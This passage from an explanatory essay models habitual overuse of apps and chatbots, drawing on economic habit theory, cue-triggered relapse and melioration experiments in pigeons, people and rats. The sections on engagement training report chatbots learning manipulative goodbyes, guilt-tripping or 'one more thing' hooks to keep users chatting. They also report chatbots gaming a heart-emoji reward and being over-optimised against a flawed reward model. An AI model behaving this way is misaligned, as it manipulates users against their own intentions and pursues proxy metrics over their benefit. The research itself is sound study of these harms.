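With $r = 0.5$, $L = 0.6$ and $b = 28$, use without temptation settles at 70 minutes a day. If a redesign then adds an immediate pull of 20 minutes, use rises by 20 minutes in the first period. Half of that increase survives in the stock, and those 10 minutes add 6 minutes of use in the second period, bringing the increase to 26 minutes. The increase is 30.8 minutes in the third period and 34.6 in the fourth, and it settles at $20/(1-0.6) = 50$. The person ends up at 120 minutes a day.

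If the redesign were undone, use would take just as long to return to 70 minutes, falling to 100 in the first period, then 94, then 89.2. By the same logic, the effect of a screen-time limit should grow over time, but in Allcott and colleagues' experiment it shrank slightly over 12 weeks. They suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded faster than their habits did.

The stock may also affect well-being directly, for example by leaving the person tired or by teaching them something. Someone who ignores later effects settles at 120 minutes whether this direct effect is good or bad. If it is bad, the level they would choose in advance, taking it fully into account, is below even 70 minutes.

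The strength of the habit affects both the level at which use settles and how long it takes to get there. In the table, $r$ stays at 0.5 and the pull stays at 20 minutes.

| $L$ | $r(1+L)$ | Long-run effect of the pull | Periods to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 28.6 minutes | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 50 minutes | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 200 minutes | 13.5 |
| 1.1 | 1.05 | Never settles | Never |

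With three-week periods and $L$ at 0.9, use takes about 40 weeks to close half the gap to its steady level. Researchers who followed such a user for a few months would see use keep rising and might wrongly conclude that it would never settle. Allcott and colleagues' estimates for social media put $r(1+L)$ at about 0.64, well within the stable range.

### What stops the growth

When $L$ is 1.1, the same pull raises use by 20 minutes, then 31, 42.6 and 54.7, with each step larger than the last, so something outside this simple model has to stop the growth. The formula for the long-run effect applies only when $r(1+L)$ is below 1, so its result here, minus 200 minutes, is not valid.

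One limit on use is the length of the day. If the person has 300 free minutes a day, use climbs to 300 and stays there. This level is stable, because after one period at 250 minutes the person would again want more than 300. Removing the product's 20-minute pull would not reduce use, because the person would still want 358 minutes. At 120 minutes in the earlier example, the same change eventually cuts use by 50 minutes. People can also exceed the 300-minute limit by taking time from sleep.

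Satiation can stop the growth sooner. Suppose that each minute of stock adds 1.1 minutes of use until the stock reaches 120, and only 0.4 minutes after that. Suppose also that beginners find the product slightly off-putting, so that $b + T$ is −6 and people with very little stock don't use it. Use then has three steady states, at zero, 60 and 130 minutes. The middle one is unstable and is the dividing line in Becker and Murphy's account.

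A redesign that adds 3 minutes of pull has little effect on people who are already heavy users, because it raises the upper level only from 130 to 135 minutes. But it also halves the dividing line from 60 to 30, so someone with a stock of 40, who was drifting towards quitting, now climbs to heavy use of 135 minutes.

If use has only one steady level and that level is stable, use eventually returns to it after a temporary shock. Massin, Nguyen-Van and colleagues (2025), in *Hysteresis in Addictive Consumption Depends on Time Preferences*, looked for lasting effects of France's first Covid-19 lockdown. In autumn 2021, they surveyed about 1,000 adults on their current leisure screen use and their recalled use before and during the lockdown. Average use rose from 3.2 hours a day in January 2020 to 3.8 during the lockdown, then fell to 3.0 by September 2021.

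The average does not show that some differences in use persisted. After accounting for people's use before the lockdown, Massin and colleagues found that those who had used screens more during it still tended to use them more in September 2021. They found similar persistence for alcohol and tobacco. For tobacco it was strongest among present-focused smokers, but present focus made no clear difference for screens. Some people may have moved to a second stable level, but they may also have been returning slowly to the old one, or have made job or housing changes that outlasted the lockdown. They may also have misremembered their use 20 months earlier.

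### Cues and lapses

The simple model predicts a smooth approach to a steady level, but attempts to quit often follow a very different path. *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002) reports that 70% of smokers in 2000 said they wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day, but only 4.7% abstained for more than three months. Addicts sometimes describe taking a drug as a mistake even while they are taking it. Present focus can't easily explain this, because a present-focused person does what seems best at that moment.

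Bernheim and Rangel propose that people have two modes of thinking. In the cold mode, they consider all their options and the consequences. A cue, such as a place where they used to take a drug, can switch them into a hot mode, in which they think mainly of the high and take the drug regardless of what they had decided. The cue changes what they pay attention to, not how much they enjoy the drug.

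The formal model in Bernheim and Rangel's *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (2002) replaces the habit stock with a series of addictive states. A person moves up one state with each period of use and down one with each period of abstinence, but never returns to the state of someone who has not tried the drug. The higher their state, the more likely a cue is to trigger the hot mode when they try to abstain. In the cold mode, they know this and can enter a rehabilitation centre, which serves purely as a commitment device.

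For example, suppose that someone tries to avoid an app every day, and that their daily chance of a lapse is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on which of five steps they are on. Each lapse moves them up a step, and each day of abstinence moves them down one. In the long run they use the app on half of all days. But they spend 84% of days on the lowest or the highest step, and moving from one to the other takes 79 days on average, so they alternate between long periods of near-abstinence and near-daily use. They overuse the app, because every use is against their intentions, but their use doesn't settle at any level. Becker and Murphy's heavy user, by contrast, settles at a steady level that isn't overuse.

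The two theories also suggest different reasons why most American soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam stopped after coming home. In Becker and Murphy's model, the stress of war ended, and most soldiers' habits were too weak to keep them above the dividing line. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that the soldiers relapsed much less often than other young male addicts because they had left behind the cues that would have made them relapse. If the first explanation is right, a long enough break should protect people wherever they live afterwards, but under the second, someone who takes a month off from an app and returns to the same phone, with the same notifications, is still at risk.

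Bernheim and Rangel also object that in habit models, past use makes further use more worthwhile, whereas addicts report that the high gets weaker. Becker and Murphy's distinction between tolerance and reinforcement partly answers this, because a person can be less satisfied overall and still miss each dose more.

The cue theory is harder to apply to apps than to drugs. Bernheim and Rangel attribute the hot mode to the unusually strong effect of drugs on the brain's reward system, and they consider it reasonable to set its chance to zero for substances without this effect. Notifications are cues, but it is less clear that they make people open an app after deciding not to, or that past use makes this more likely.

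## What changes when the product learns from its users

Unlike cigarettes, feeds and chatbots change along with their users. The companies that run them base each new version partly on what people did with the last one. Habit models treat the product as fixed, so they give the level at which use settles for one version, and a new version can change that level.

### A steady state that moves

In the earlier example of habit and temptation, the long-run effect of a product's pull was 2.5 times its immediate effect. A redesign that adds 4 minutes a day at first therefore adds 10 minutes a day in the end. If a company makes one such redesign a year, someone who used the product for 70 minutes a day settles at 80, then 90, then 100. Use is stable with each version, and after a week offline it would return to that year's level, even though the rise over several years looks like a growing addiction.

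If redesigns come faster, use never settles between them. When each period adds 4 minutes of pull, use eventually rises by 10 minutes a period and stays 30 minutes below the level where it would settle under the current version. If the company then stopped changing the product, use would rise another 30 minutes and settle, but a person whose habit is too strong to settle would keep increasing their use of an unchanged product. A company could distinguish the two cases by leaving some users on an old version, but outsiders usually see only the rise.

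OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports, for example, that in the months after signing up, users send more messages a day and try new kinds of task. ChatGPT also improved a great deal over that time, so the growth could come from habit, from better answers or from people discovering new uses. The habit model can't separate these explanations, because adding 4 minutes of usefulness in the model raises use by exactly as much as adding 4 minutes of temptation.

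### Training chatbots on their users' reactions

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Meta retrains the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After releasing a version, Meta collects a sample of its conversations. Paid annotators compare alternative replies and choose the more engaging one, and Meta trains a reward model to predict their choices. Smaller models predict users' behaviour, such as whether they will write again within ten minutes. Meta then generates several replies to recent messages, adds the best-scoring ones to the training data for the next version, and trains that version further to score well. Finally, it gives the new version to a random group of users for a week and compares their use with that of people on the old one.

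Meta went through 15 versions in this way, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. Seven of those eight increased use. The largest gains were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much they used them each time. Gains like these would compound if they lasted, since three successive increases of 10% make a total increase of 33%. But a one-week test can't show whether a gain lasts, and Nie and colleagues say that model updates don't account for all of the product's growth.

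Use per active user fell by 2.9% with the twelfth version. The reward model had scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testing. Nie and colleagues conclude that they had trained the chatbot too hard on a flawed prediction of what people find engaging. They now try to keep the figure for users' conversations below 65%, and the next three versions raised use again. Errors in the reward model, not harm to users, therefore limit how far a company can train for engagement in one step, and smaller steps get around that limit.

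What a chatbot learns depends on which reaction the company rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's general assistant to attract heart emojis, which users attach to about one reply in a thousand. They chose hearts partly because these predicted return visits. A 10-percentage-point higher share of first-day replies with hearts went with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. In a live test, the version trained most strongly got 28% more hearts, but it scored worse on helpfulness and safety. It also picked up the habit of ending replies with "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often give a heart as they leave. Training on whether the user writes another message would discourage these warm goodbyes, since they tend to end the conversation.

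Chai's experiments were an early version of the same approach. Irvine and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the reward model's training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, with no sign of levelling off at 24 million examples. A popular chatbot may therefore become more engaging partly because its users supply more training data. By contrast, when Chai made users wait one extra second for each reply, conversations became 3% shorter.

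To measure retention, Chai gave each version of the chatbot to at least 10,000 new users and followed them for 30 days. The reward model's advantage grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of days. Irvine and colleagues took this to mean that the share of users who stay decays exponentially, but exponential decay would make the advantage grow linearly with the number of days. The logarithmic pattern fits a power law better, and Chai's later *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) uses a power law to describe how engagement declines. Under a power law, people leave more and more slowly. If the share of active users fell with the square root of time, for example, half of those active on the first day would remain on day 4, a quarter on day 16 and an eighth on day 64. Most people would leave within weeks, but those who remained would be increasingly likely to stay, and only they could settle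 at a stable harmful level of use.

### When more engagement means less benefit

The model by Kleinberg and colleagues of a person with an impulsive and a deliberate self shows when tuning for engagement helps users and when it hurts them. After each item, the deliberate self wants to see another with probability $q$. While it does, each item is worth $v$ to the person on average, and the time it takes would be worth $W$ elsewhere. Items after that are worth nothing, and $p$ is, as before, the chance that the impulsive self moves on to the next one anyway. The average session length and the average net benefit are then

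$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the person wanted, and the second covers the items they watched after they had seen enough. The table uses invented values of $v = 3$ and $W = 1$.

| Content | $p$ | $q$ | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
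| Harder to stop | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 9 |
| Much harder to stop | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.929 | 14 | 28 |

A session of 14 items can therefore be worth either 1 or 28 to the user. A company that sees only session lengths cannot tell which, and more experiments don't help if they also measure only session lengths.

If the company keeps making the content harder to stop watching, sessions reach 15 items when $p$ is about 0.91. The person's net benefit is then zero, and they quit if $p$ rises any further. Just below that point, visits are still barely worthwhile, so the person keeps coming back and watches about three times as much as they want to. They would be much better off if the same content were easier to stop watching. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only $p$, the value that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no net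 benefit.

A change in content usually has several effects at once. Suppose content that is harder to stop is also somewhat more enjoyable, so that $v = 3 + p$. As $p$ rises from zero, sessions lengthen from 5 items to about 6 and the benefit rises from 10 to 11.5. After that the benefit falls, reaching zero when sessions are almost 20 items long. Engagement is therefore a good guide to benefit only until sessions reach about 6 items, and because session length rises smoothly throughout, it can't be used to tell where the benefit starts to fall.

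Content can also maximise engagement at the user's expense without being hard to stop, if each item offers less value and the whole takes longer. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. A chatbot that spreads an answer over ten messages has the same fault.

A company can learn more by asking users how long they wanted to stay. The difference between that and how long they actually stayed indicates $p$. The company can also ask users to rate their sessions. In the model, if $p$ is larger than $q$, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer. However, a company shouldn't simply minimise regretted time, because regretted time is also zero for people who never open the app.

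In the model, people are protected from serious harm because they stay away once visits stop being worthwhile. This assumes that they correctly judge the value of a visit before they start, and that past visits don't make the next one harder to resist. Someone who has built up a habit, or who remembers the good videos but forgets the hour that followed, may keep returning even when visits do them more harm than good.

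### What happens after a goodbye

When people say goodbye to a chatbot, their deliberate self has presumably had enough, so what happens next gives a rough measure of $p$. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative messages copied from real apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

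After a friendly farewell, people sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they sent 3.6 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds. If each message counts as an item in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, this reply raised $p$ from 0.19 to 0.78. The other tactics had smaller effects. People sent 1.6 more messages when the chatbot pretended to grab them by the arm, and 0.9 more when it said it existed only for them and begged them to stay.

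Enjoyment does not explain why people stayed. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but expected enjoyment stayed at about 57. The effect was as large after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. Three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and over 40% were polite about it, as they might be with a person who wouldn't let them go.

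De Freitas and colleagues measured how common such messages are by testing six companion apps with 200 goodbyes each. GPT-4o played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges. The share of manipulative replies was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

These figures don't show that training for engagement causes manipulative goodbyes. Chai, which has published experiments on that kind of training, had the lowest rate of the five commercial companion apps. Several of the apps also let users choose among characters, so some of the replies may reflect how a clingy or dramatic character was written.

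The experiments also did not test whether people used the chatbot more the next day. An extra 82 seconds is little on its own. If it happened once a day and the effect never faded, the habit model's multiplier of 2.5 would raise the added time to about three and a half minutes a day. But people may learn that the "one more thing" is rarely worth hearing, which would shrink the effect.

General assistants can prolong conversations in milder ways. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, one participant complained that "every chat ends with a series of questions" and compared this to social media. Participants often tried to set their own limits and said the chatbot resisted when they wanted to stop. Interviews can't show how often this happens. A closing question can also be useful, such as when the user's request was unclear.

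### Platforms that look further ahead

A company that cares about next year's use may want people to use its product less today. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023) model this in *Learning to Suggest Breaks* with predator-prey equations from ecology, treating use as the predator and interest as the prey. High interest increases use, but heavy use depletes interest until use falls and interest can recover.

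Let $\lambda$ be how often a person asks an app for content, $z$ their interest on a scale from 0 to 1, and $k$ the share of requests to which the app responds by suggesting a break. Then

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \lambda\,[\beta(1-k)z - \alpha], \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = z\,[\gamma(1-z) - \delta(1-k)\lambda].$$

Here $\beta$ is how strongly good content reinforces use, $\alpha$ is how fast use fades without it, $\gamma$ is how fast interest recovers and $\delta$ is how fast content uses it up. If the content is good enough to keep the person at all, use swings up and down by less and less until it settles at

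$$\lambda^* = \frac{\gamma}{\delta}\cdot\frac{1}{1-k}\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{\beta(1-k)}\right).$$

This steady state is stable even against large disturbances, as long as some use and some interest remain. Breaks raise the level of use only if $\beta$ is more than twice $\alpha$, and the best share of breaks for the company is then $1 - 2\alpha/\beta$. For example, suppose $\beta$ is four times $\alpha$, and $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are equal. Without breaks, the person settles at 0.75 requests per unit of time, with interest reduced to 0.25. If the app suggests a break half the time, interest recovers to 0.5 and requests rise by a third, to 1.

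However, only half of those requests now return content, so the person sees a third less of it (0.5 items per unit of time instead of 0.75). In this model, breaks always reduce how much content people see, even when they lead to more requests. A company that counts visits would therefore suggest breaks to people whom its content hooks strongly, but a company paid for every advert between videos would not suggest them to anyone.

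Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method on simulated users based on a million real film ratings. Choosing breaks separately for each user raised long-term engagement by about 6%. But the simulated users followed a version of the same equations, so this shows only that the method can find good break schedules if people behave as the model assumes. The method also still optimises for engagement. Saig and Rosenfeld expect well-being to go along with it, but the breaks are chosen to protect future use, and the amount of use that a person can sustain for years may be more than is good for them.

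Some companies optimise for engagement over longer periods. Pinterest's *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes training a recommender on what users do later, not just on whether they click. Pinterest judges the results by successful sessions, total time spent, actions such as saving a picture, and the number of people active each day, week and month. It treats successful sessions as a sign of lasting value partly because they correlate with how many days people were active in the past two weeks. These all measure use, so optimising for them should discourage clickbait that drives people away within a month, but not a habit that keeps them coming back against their own wishes.

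Training for long-term benefit is harder. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, points out that companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes, which are difficult to turn into frequent training signals. A chat gives the company a new data point with every message, whereas a survey about the user's sleep and friendships might give it one every three months, and any change could have many causes besides the product.

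### Whether the risk of losing users restrains companies

A platform that harms its users may lose those who notice. Suppose it earns 1 from each user with a mild feed and 1.5 with a harmful but more engaging one, and that informed users leave if the feed is harmful. If a fifth of users are informed, the harmful feed earns $0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$ per original user, which is more than the mild feed earns. If half are informed, the harmful feed earns only 0.75, so the platform does better with the mild feed, and uninformed users are protected too.

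*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models this trade-off and adds a smaller competitor. In the model, competition can make users worse off, because if informed users move to the competitor, the dominant platform has only uninformed users left and no reason to limit how harmful its feed is. When few users are informed, weakening the dominant platform cannot make users better off. When many are informed, competition helps, because the platform has to show less harmful content to keep them. In between, if the dominant platform has a large enough advantage, users are worse off with competition than with a monopoly, because keeping the informed users would require such a mild feed that the platform lets them leave.

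Banchio and colleagues argue that governments should combine competition policy with content rules and efforts to inform users. In their model, informing users makes feeds less harmful but can strengthen the dominant platform, because a milder feed attracts everyone. Their results are theoretical, and each person in the model is permanently informed or uninformed. Real people may learn from experience, and a platform's most harmful feed would then gradually lose the users it depends on.

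The way a company charges also matters. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee for a chatbot brings in no more money by sending more messages, and each message uses computing power that the company pays for. The company mainly needs subscribers to renew, which they can decide calmly and away from the chat, so it has a reason to make the chatbot useful and not merely hard to leave. But a strong habit also makes renewal more likely, and many companion apps combine subscriptions with in-app purchases or adverts. Funding doesn't neatly explain how the apps respond to goodbyes. Of the five commercial apps, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carry adverts, and these three include the apps with the highest and lowest rates of manipulation.

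Reputation works best against faults that people can see, as when OpenAI quickly withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update. De Freitas and colleagues tested how visible manipulative goodbyes are by showing 1,137 people a short exchange with a fictional app and asking whether they would stop using it. On a 100-point scale, the intention to quit averaged 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 when the chatbot grabbed the user's arm, and 70 when it begged them not to leave. It averaged 43 when the chatbot said it had one more thing to say, the message that had kept people chatting longest in the earlier experiment. If these intentions match what users do, a company that drops whatever drives people away will drop the begging but keep the "one more thing" message.

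## Laboratory experiments on stable overconsumption

In a laboratory, researchers can set the rule for how consumption now affects later payoffs, keep it fixed and watch where behaviour settles. With real products, nobody knows exactly how an hour with a chatbot or a feed changes the value of later hours, and the product keeps changing. Researchers also know which level of consumption would have been best under their rule, so they can measure overconsumption without asking people what they would have chosen.

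### Pigeons that settle for less food

In 1981 William Vaughan gave pigeons two keys whose rates of food depended on how the birds had recently divided their time. The pigeons moved towards the key with the higher current rate, both in a condition where this led to the most food overall and in one where it led to less. Bland, Cowie and colleagues (2018), in *Melioration revisited*, repeated the experiment and switched the conditions back and forth. Most of their pigeons changed their choices after each switch, so the birds' poor choices came from the condition in force at the time rather than from a lasting habit.

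Herrnstein describes two pigeons that started close to the best strategy and then abandoned it. The timer that released food for one option ran only while the pigeon was working on that option. The timer for the other ran all the time, and the food waited until the pigeon came for it. A pigeon therefore does best by spending most of its time on the first option and checking the second occasionally. The two birds began by spending at most a quarter of their time on the second option. Over several weeks of daily sessions, they spent more and more time there, until both options gave the same amount of food per unit of time spent on them. By then the birds were getting over a third less food. Across the whole experiment, pigeons got less food than they would have by choosing at random.

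Losses of this size are typical. Herrnstein and colleagues put the losses at between a quarter and a third of the available rewards in half a dozen similar experiments on rats and pigeons. They also cite an exception, in which pigeons overused the tempting option, but by much less than melioration predicts.

Melioration may not explain how the birds reach their final level, however. In *Choice in Transition*, Myerson and Hale found that the way pigeons' preferences shifted after payoffs changed contradicted melioration and fitted a rival theory, the kinetic model. The two theories can predict the same final behaviour but different paths to it, so experiments on the final level don't show how quickly overuse develops.

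### People and the money machine

Herrnstein, Vaughan and Prelec gave 17 people a similar problem. The participants earned a few cents each time they pressed either of two keys. They then had to wait $2+4x$ seconds after key 1 or $4+4x$ seconds after key 2, where $x$ was the share of key 1 in their last ten presses. A press of key 1 therefore saved two seconds but added 0.4 seconds to each of ten waits, so it lost two seconds overall. Someone who always pressed key 1 would wait six seconds each time, compared with four for someone who always pressed key 2.

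The 17 volunteers had 100 practice presses and then ten minutes to earn money. None found the best strategy. Sixteen pressed key 1 more often than key 2, and over 40% of the volunteers pressed key 1 at least nine times in ten. Herrnstein adds that some people worked through several long sessions without any systematic change.

In the 1993 experiments, Herrnstein and colleagues varied the task to find out when people do this. Participants operated an on-screen "money machine" that dropped coins from a left or a right hopper. Their recent choices determined the value of each coin in some versions, and how long each one-cent coin took to fall in others. After a practice period, they had 400 paid choices or 15 minutes of paid time, and they typically earned about $10. In the table, the tempting option is the one that melioration leads people to overuse. The last column gives its average share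 of choices in the second half of the paid period.

| What past choices changed | Past choices that counted | People | Best share | Melioration's prediction | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin value; tempting option lowers both payoffs, its own faster | 6 | 32 | 14% | 80% | 20–30% |
| The same | 20 | 32 | 14% | 80% | 30–40% |
| Coin value; tempting option lowers its own payoff and raises the other | 6 or 20 | 16 | 33% | 75% | 53–64% |
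| Coin value; constant gap between options | 10 | 20 | 0% | 100% | 31% |
| Falling time; constant gap between options | 10 | 24 | 0% | 100% | 78% |

The experiments in the first two rows have nearly the same structure as the earlier example of a chatbot and a circle of friends, in which the best share was 20% and melioration led to 80%. Yet people ended much closer to the best share than to the one melioration predicts, and they improved during the session. A payoff rule under which melioration earns less is therefore not enough to produce severe overuse. These participants saw the value of every coin as a number and felt the effects of a choice within 6 or 20 further choices, which was enough for most of them to do fairly well.

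Participants did much worse when they had to judge time. With a constant gap between the options, the average participant chose the tempting one 31% of the time when it paid larger coins and 78% when it paid coins sooner. Herrnstein and colleagues suggest that seconds are harder to track than printed values, and that people may also be impatient, because they enjoy a shorter wait immediately but can't spend the money until later.

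To separate these explanations, the researchers had 64 people play one round in which coins were gains and another in which they were losses. When coins are losses, the player wants them to fall as slowly as possible. Choosing the faster coin helps because it makes later coins slower, so an impatient player, who tends to choose the faster coin, should do better with losses. People did slightly better with losses, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Impatience may play a part in this task, but it seems to be a small one.

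The delay before the consequences mattered more. Participants who were earning money chose the tempting option about 46% of the time when only their last three choices affected the speed of the coins, and about 85% of the time when their last ten did. Three choices took roughly 15 seconds, so even an effect that appeared and disappeared within that time was too slow for many people to use well.

In several versions with options whose payoffs crossed, people split their choices about evenly. This could be a compromise between melioration and the best strategy, or it could be guessing. Herrnstein and colleagues concede that some participants may have chosen more or less at random. Someone who chooses at random will also show a steady average, even though nothing pulls their choices back towards it.

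### What helps people choose better

Telling people about the rule made them choose the tempting option less often, but didn't stop them from choosing it. In the last third of the falling-time task session, 12 people who got no hint chose it 86% of the time. Another 12 were warned that repeated choices might change the speed of both options, and they chose it 73% of the time. A further 12 were told exactly which option slowed both down, and they still chose it 40% of the time.

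The group with the vague warning got worse with practice, from 58% in the first two thirds of the session to 73% in the last third. When asked why they had ignored the hints, some people said the results of their own choices had made them doubt the instructions. Among people given no hint, those who could explain their strategy most clearly did worst. They said they had picked the shorter wait each time. Herrnstein and colleagues also found people who could state a good rule after the session but had not followed it.

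Later studies mostly use a version with random rewards. Sims and colleagues gave 12 students 800 choices between two buttons, each of which paid either two cents or nothing. The better button's chance of paying was $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{n}{10}$, where $n$ is how many of the student's last ten choices went to that button. The tempting button's chance was always higher, at $\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{n}{10}$. A student could expect to earn $10.67 by always pressing the better button and $5.33 by always pressing the tempting one.

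The students averaged $7.72, slightly less than the $8 they could have expected from choosing by coin toss. Seven clearly favoured the tempting button and three the better one. The group's average didn't change significantly over the 800 choices, although at least two students shifted towards the better button. Even the student who pressed the tempting button most often kept pressing the other one too.

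Neth, Sims and Gray (2006), in *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, tested whether feedback would help. They used the same rule and 800 choices with 30 students in three groups of ten. Every ten choices, two of the groups saw a message showing how much they could expect to win if they carried on as they were and how much they would win with the best strategy. The forecast covered the next 20 choices for one group and the rest of the session for the other.

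| Feedback | Share of choices to better button | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | $7.27 |
| Forecast for next 20 choices | 46% | $7.81 |
| Forecast for rest of session | 55% | $8.18 |

These differences were not statistically significant, and at least half of each group still favoured the tempting button. In the group with the longest forecast, three students found the best strategy within the first 80 choices and then used it almost without exception, each pressing the better button about 750 times, while five others favoured the tempting button overall. Students who had found the best strategy rarely went back. Students seem to have settled at two steady levels rather than one, with feedback helping a few to move from the tempting button to the better one.

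An earlier version of the feedback, in which some participants got a report on each block of ten choices, had failed completely. The arithmetic of the task explains why. Someone who has been pressing only the tempting button can expect 3.3 rewards from pressing it ten more times, but only 3.0 from switching to the better button, because that button's chance of giving a reward starts at zero and takes ten choices to recover. Switching breaks even at the eleventh choice, and over 20 choices it brings 9.7 rewards against 6.7. A report that covers too short a period can therefore make the wrong button look better. Similarly, a person who gives up an app for a weekend may correctly observe that the weekend was worse without learning what a month would be like.

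Other changes to the task have worked better. Besides giving people unrewarded practice, Tunney and Shanks reduced melioration in *A re-examination of melioration and rational choice* by turning the payoffs into losses, according to Neth and colleagues. Elsie Kudadjie-Gyamfi and Howard Rachlin found in 1996 that people made better long-run choices when the choices came in groups of three, with a pause between groups, than when they were evenly spaced. Sims and colleagues cite studies in which on-screen cues about the current state of the task helped, and one in which people chose the immediate reward more often when they had to hold other information in memory. Autoplay removes the pause between choices and a tired user has less attention to spare, so the findings on pauses and memory suggest that people will choose worse in a feed late at night than in a laboratory.

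Sims and colleagues argue that melioration can be rational given what a person has had the chance to see. Their ideal learner had to work out how many past choices mattered, which sequences of choices were equivalent, and how likely each button was to pay in each case. For about half of the students, the evidence after 400 choices indicated that always pressing the tempting button would pay the most. The students who pressed the better button most often and least often were both choosing close to optimally, given their own experience.

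This kind of mistake can sustain itself because people who never press the better button ten times in a row never see the rewards it gives after that. Their use is steady only because they lack evidence, and a long enough trial of the alternative could end this pattern. But in the tasks with hints, people had the evidence and many still chose badly, so a lack of evidence only partly explains the mistake.

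All these human experiments involve a few dollars, about an hour, and a forced choice between two options. Money doesn't become less enjoyable over 800 choices, and a two-cent reward doesn't cause cravings the next day. The experiments therefore test whether people can settle at a poor level without craving or habit, and many do when consequences are delayed and hard to discern. The experiments can't show how large the loss would be with a real product. They also didn't test stability directly, which would require moving people away from their usual level and seeing whether they return to it.

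### Rats with longer access to cocaine

In drug experiments, unlike the button tasks, the reward changes the animal that takes it. In 1998 Serge Ahmed and George Koob published an experiment in *Science* in which rats could press a lever for an intravenous dose of cocaine. Some rats had access for one hour a day and others for six. Intake stayed low and steady in the one-hour group but rose gradually over days in the six-hour group. The six-hour rats came to take more even in the first part of each session, so the extra time alone did not explain the increase.

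Rats normally space out their doses and take more when each dose is smaller, as if keeping the amount of drug in the body near a target. Ahmed and Koob found that rats whose intake had escalated took more cocaine across a range of dose sizes, and concluded that the target, which they called the hedonic set point, had risen. On this account, a rat's intake is stable within any one day, but long access raises the level it returns to.

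The researchers then took the cocaine away for a month. When the rats got it back, their intake escalated again and reached a higher level than before. This comes closer to a test of stability than the button tasks do, and the month of abstinence clearly didn't reset the animals. But intake rose past its old level instead of returning to it, and the sessions ran for only a few weeks, too short a time to show whether it would eventually have settled.

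At the start, Ahmed and Koob varied only the hours of access. Applied to software, their result suggests that a product could be harmless when people can use it for an hour a day but harmful when they can use it at any time. This is only a suggestion, because cocaine acts directly on the brain's dopamine system in a way that a video doesn't, and a rat in a test chamber has almost nothing else to do.

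### When rats can choose something else

Ahmed's group later tested how much that last point matters. In 2007 Magalie Lenoir and colleagues let rats choose several times a day between a dose of cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, but not both. About 94% of the rats preferred the sweet water. Larger doses of cocaine didn't reverse the preference, and it held even in rats whose cocaine intake had already escalated.

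Lauriane Cantin and colleagues reported in 2010 that the amount of past cocaine use affected rats' choices less than one might expect. Even among the rats with the heaviest history of use, fewer than 15% went on choosing cocaine over a sweet drink. These results support Heyman's view that heavy use depends on what else is available. Most rats that take cocaine for six hours a day, and so appear compulsive, will stop if they are offered a sweet drink.

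This result has limits. A rat tastes sugar at once but feels an intravenous drug some seconds later, and animals strongly favour quick rewards, so the delay may explain part of the preference. The result also varies between drugs. Lenoir and colleagues found in 2013 that extended access to heroin made rats choose it more often over the sweet alternative. Finally, the minority of rats that keep choosing cocaine may matter most for understanding addiction, and an average across all the rats would conceal them.

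The alternative reward most relevant to companion chatbots is social contact. In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues trained rats to press one lever for a drug, such as methamphetamine, and another to open a door to a second rat. The rats, including those that scored high on a measure of addiction-like behaviour, overwhelmingly chose the other rat. The preference weakened when the researchers delayed the meeting or paired it with a shock.

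A person's friends are often asleep, at work or annoyed, while a chatbot answers within seconds. If people respond to delay as these rats did, the delay in reaching friends could affect how much someone uses a chatbot as much as any feature of the chatbot. We can't infer from the experiment that they do, because a chatbot, unlike methamphetamine, competes with friends by imitating them. But the result is a reason to record what alternatives heavy users have before concluding that the product has made them dependent on it.

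### Wanting more without liking it more

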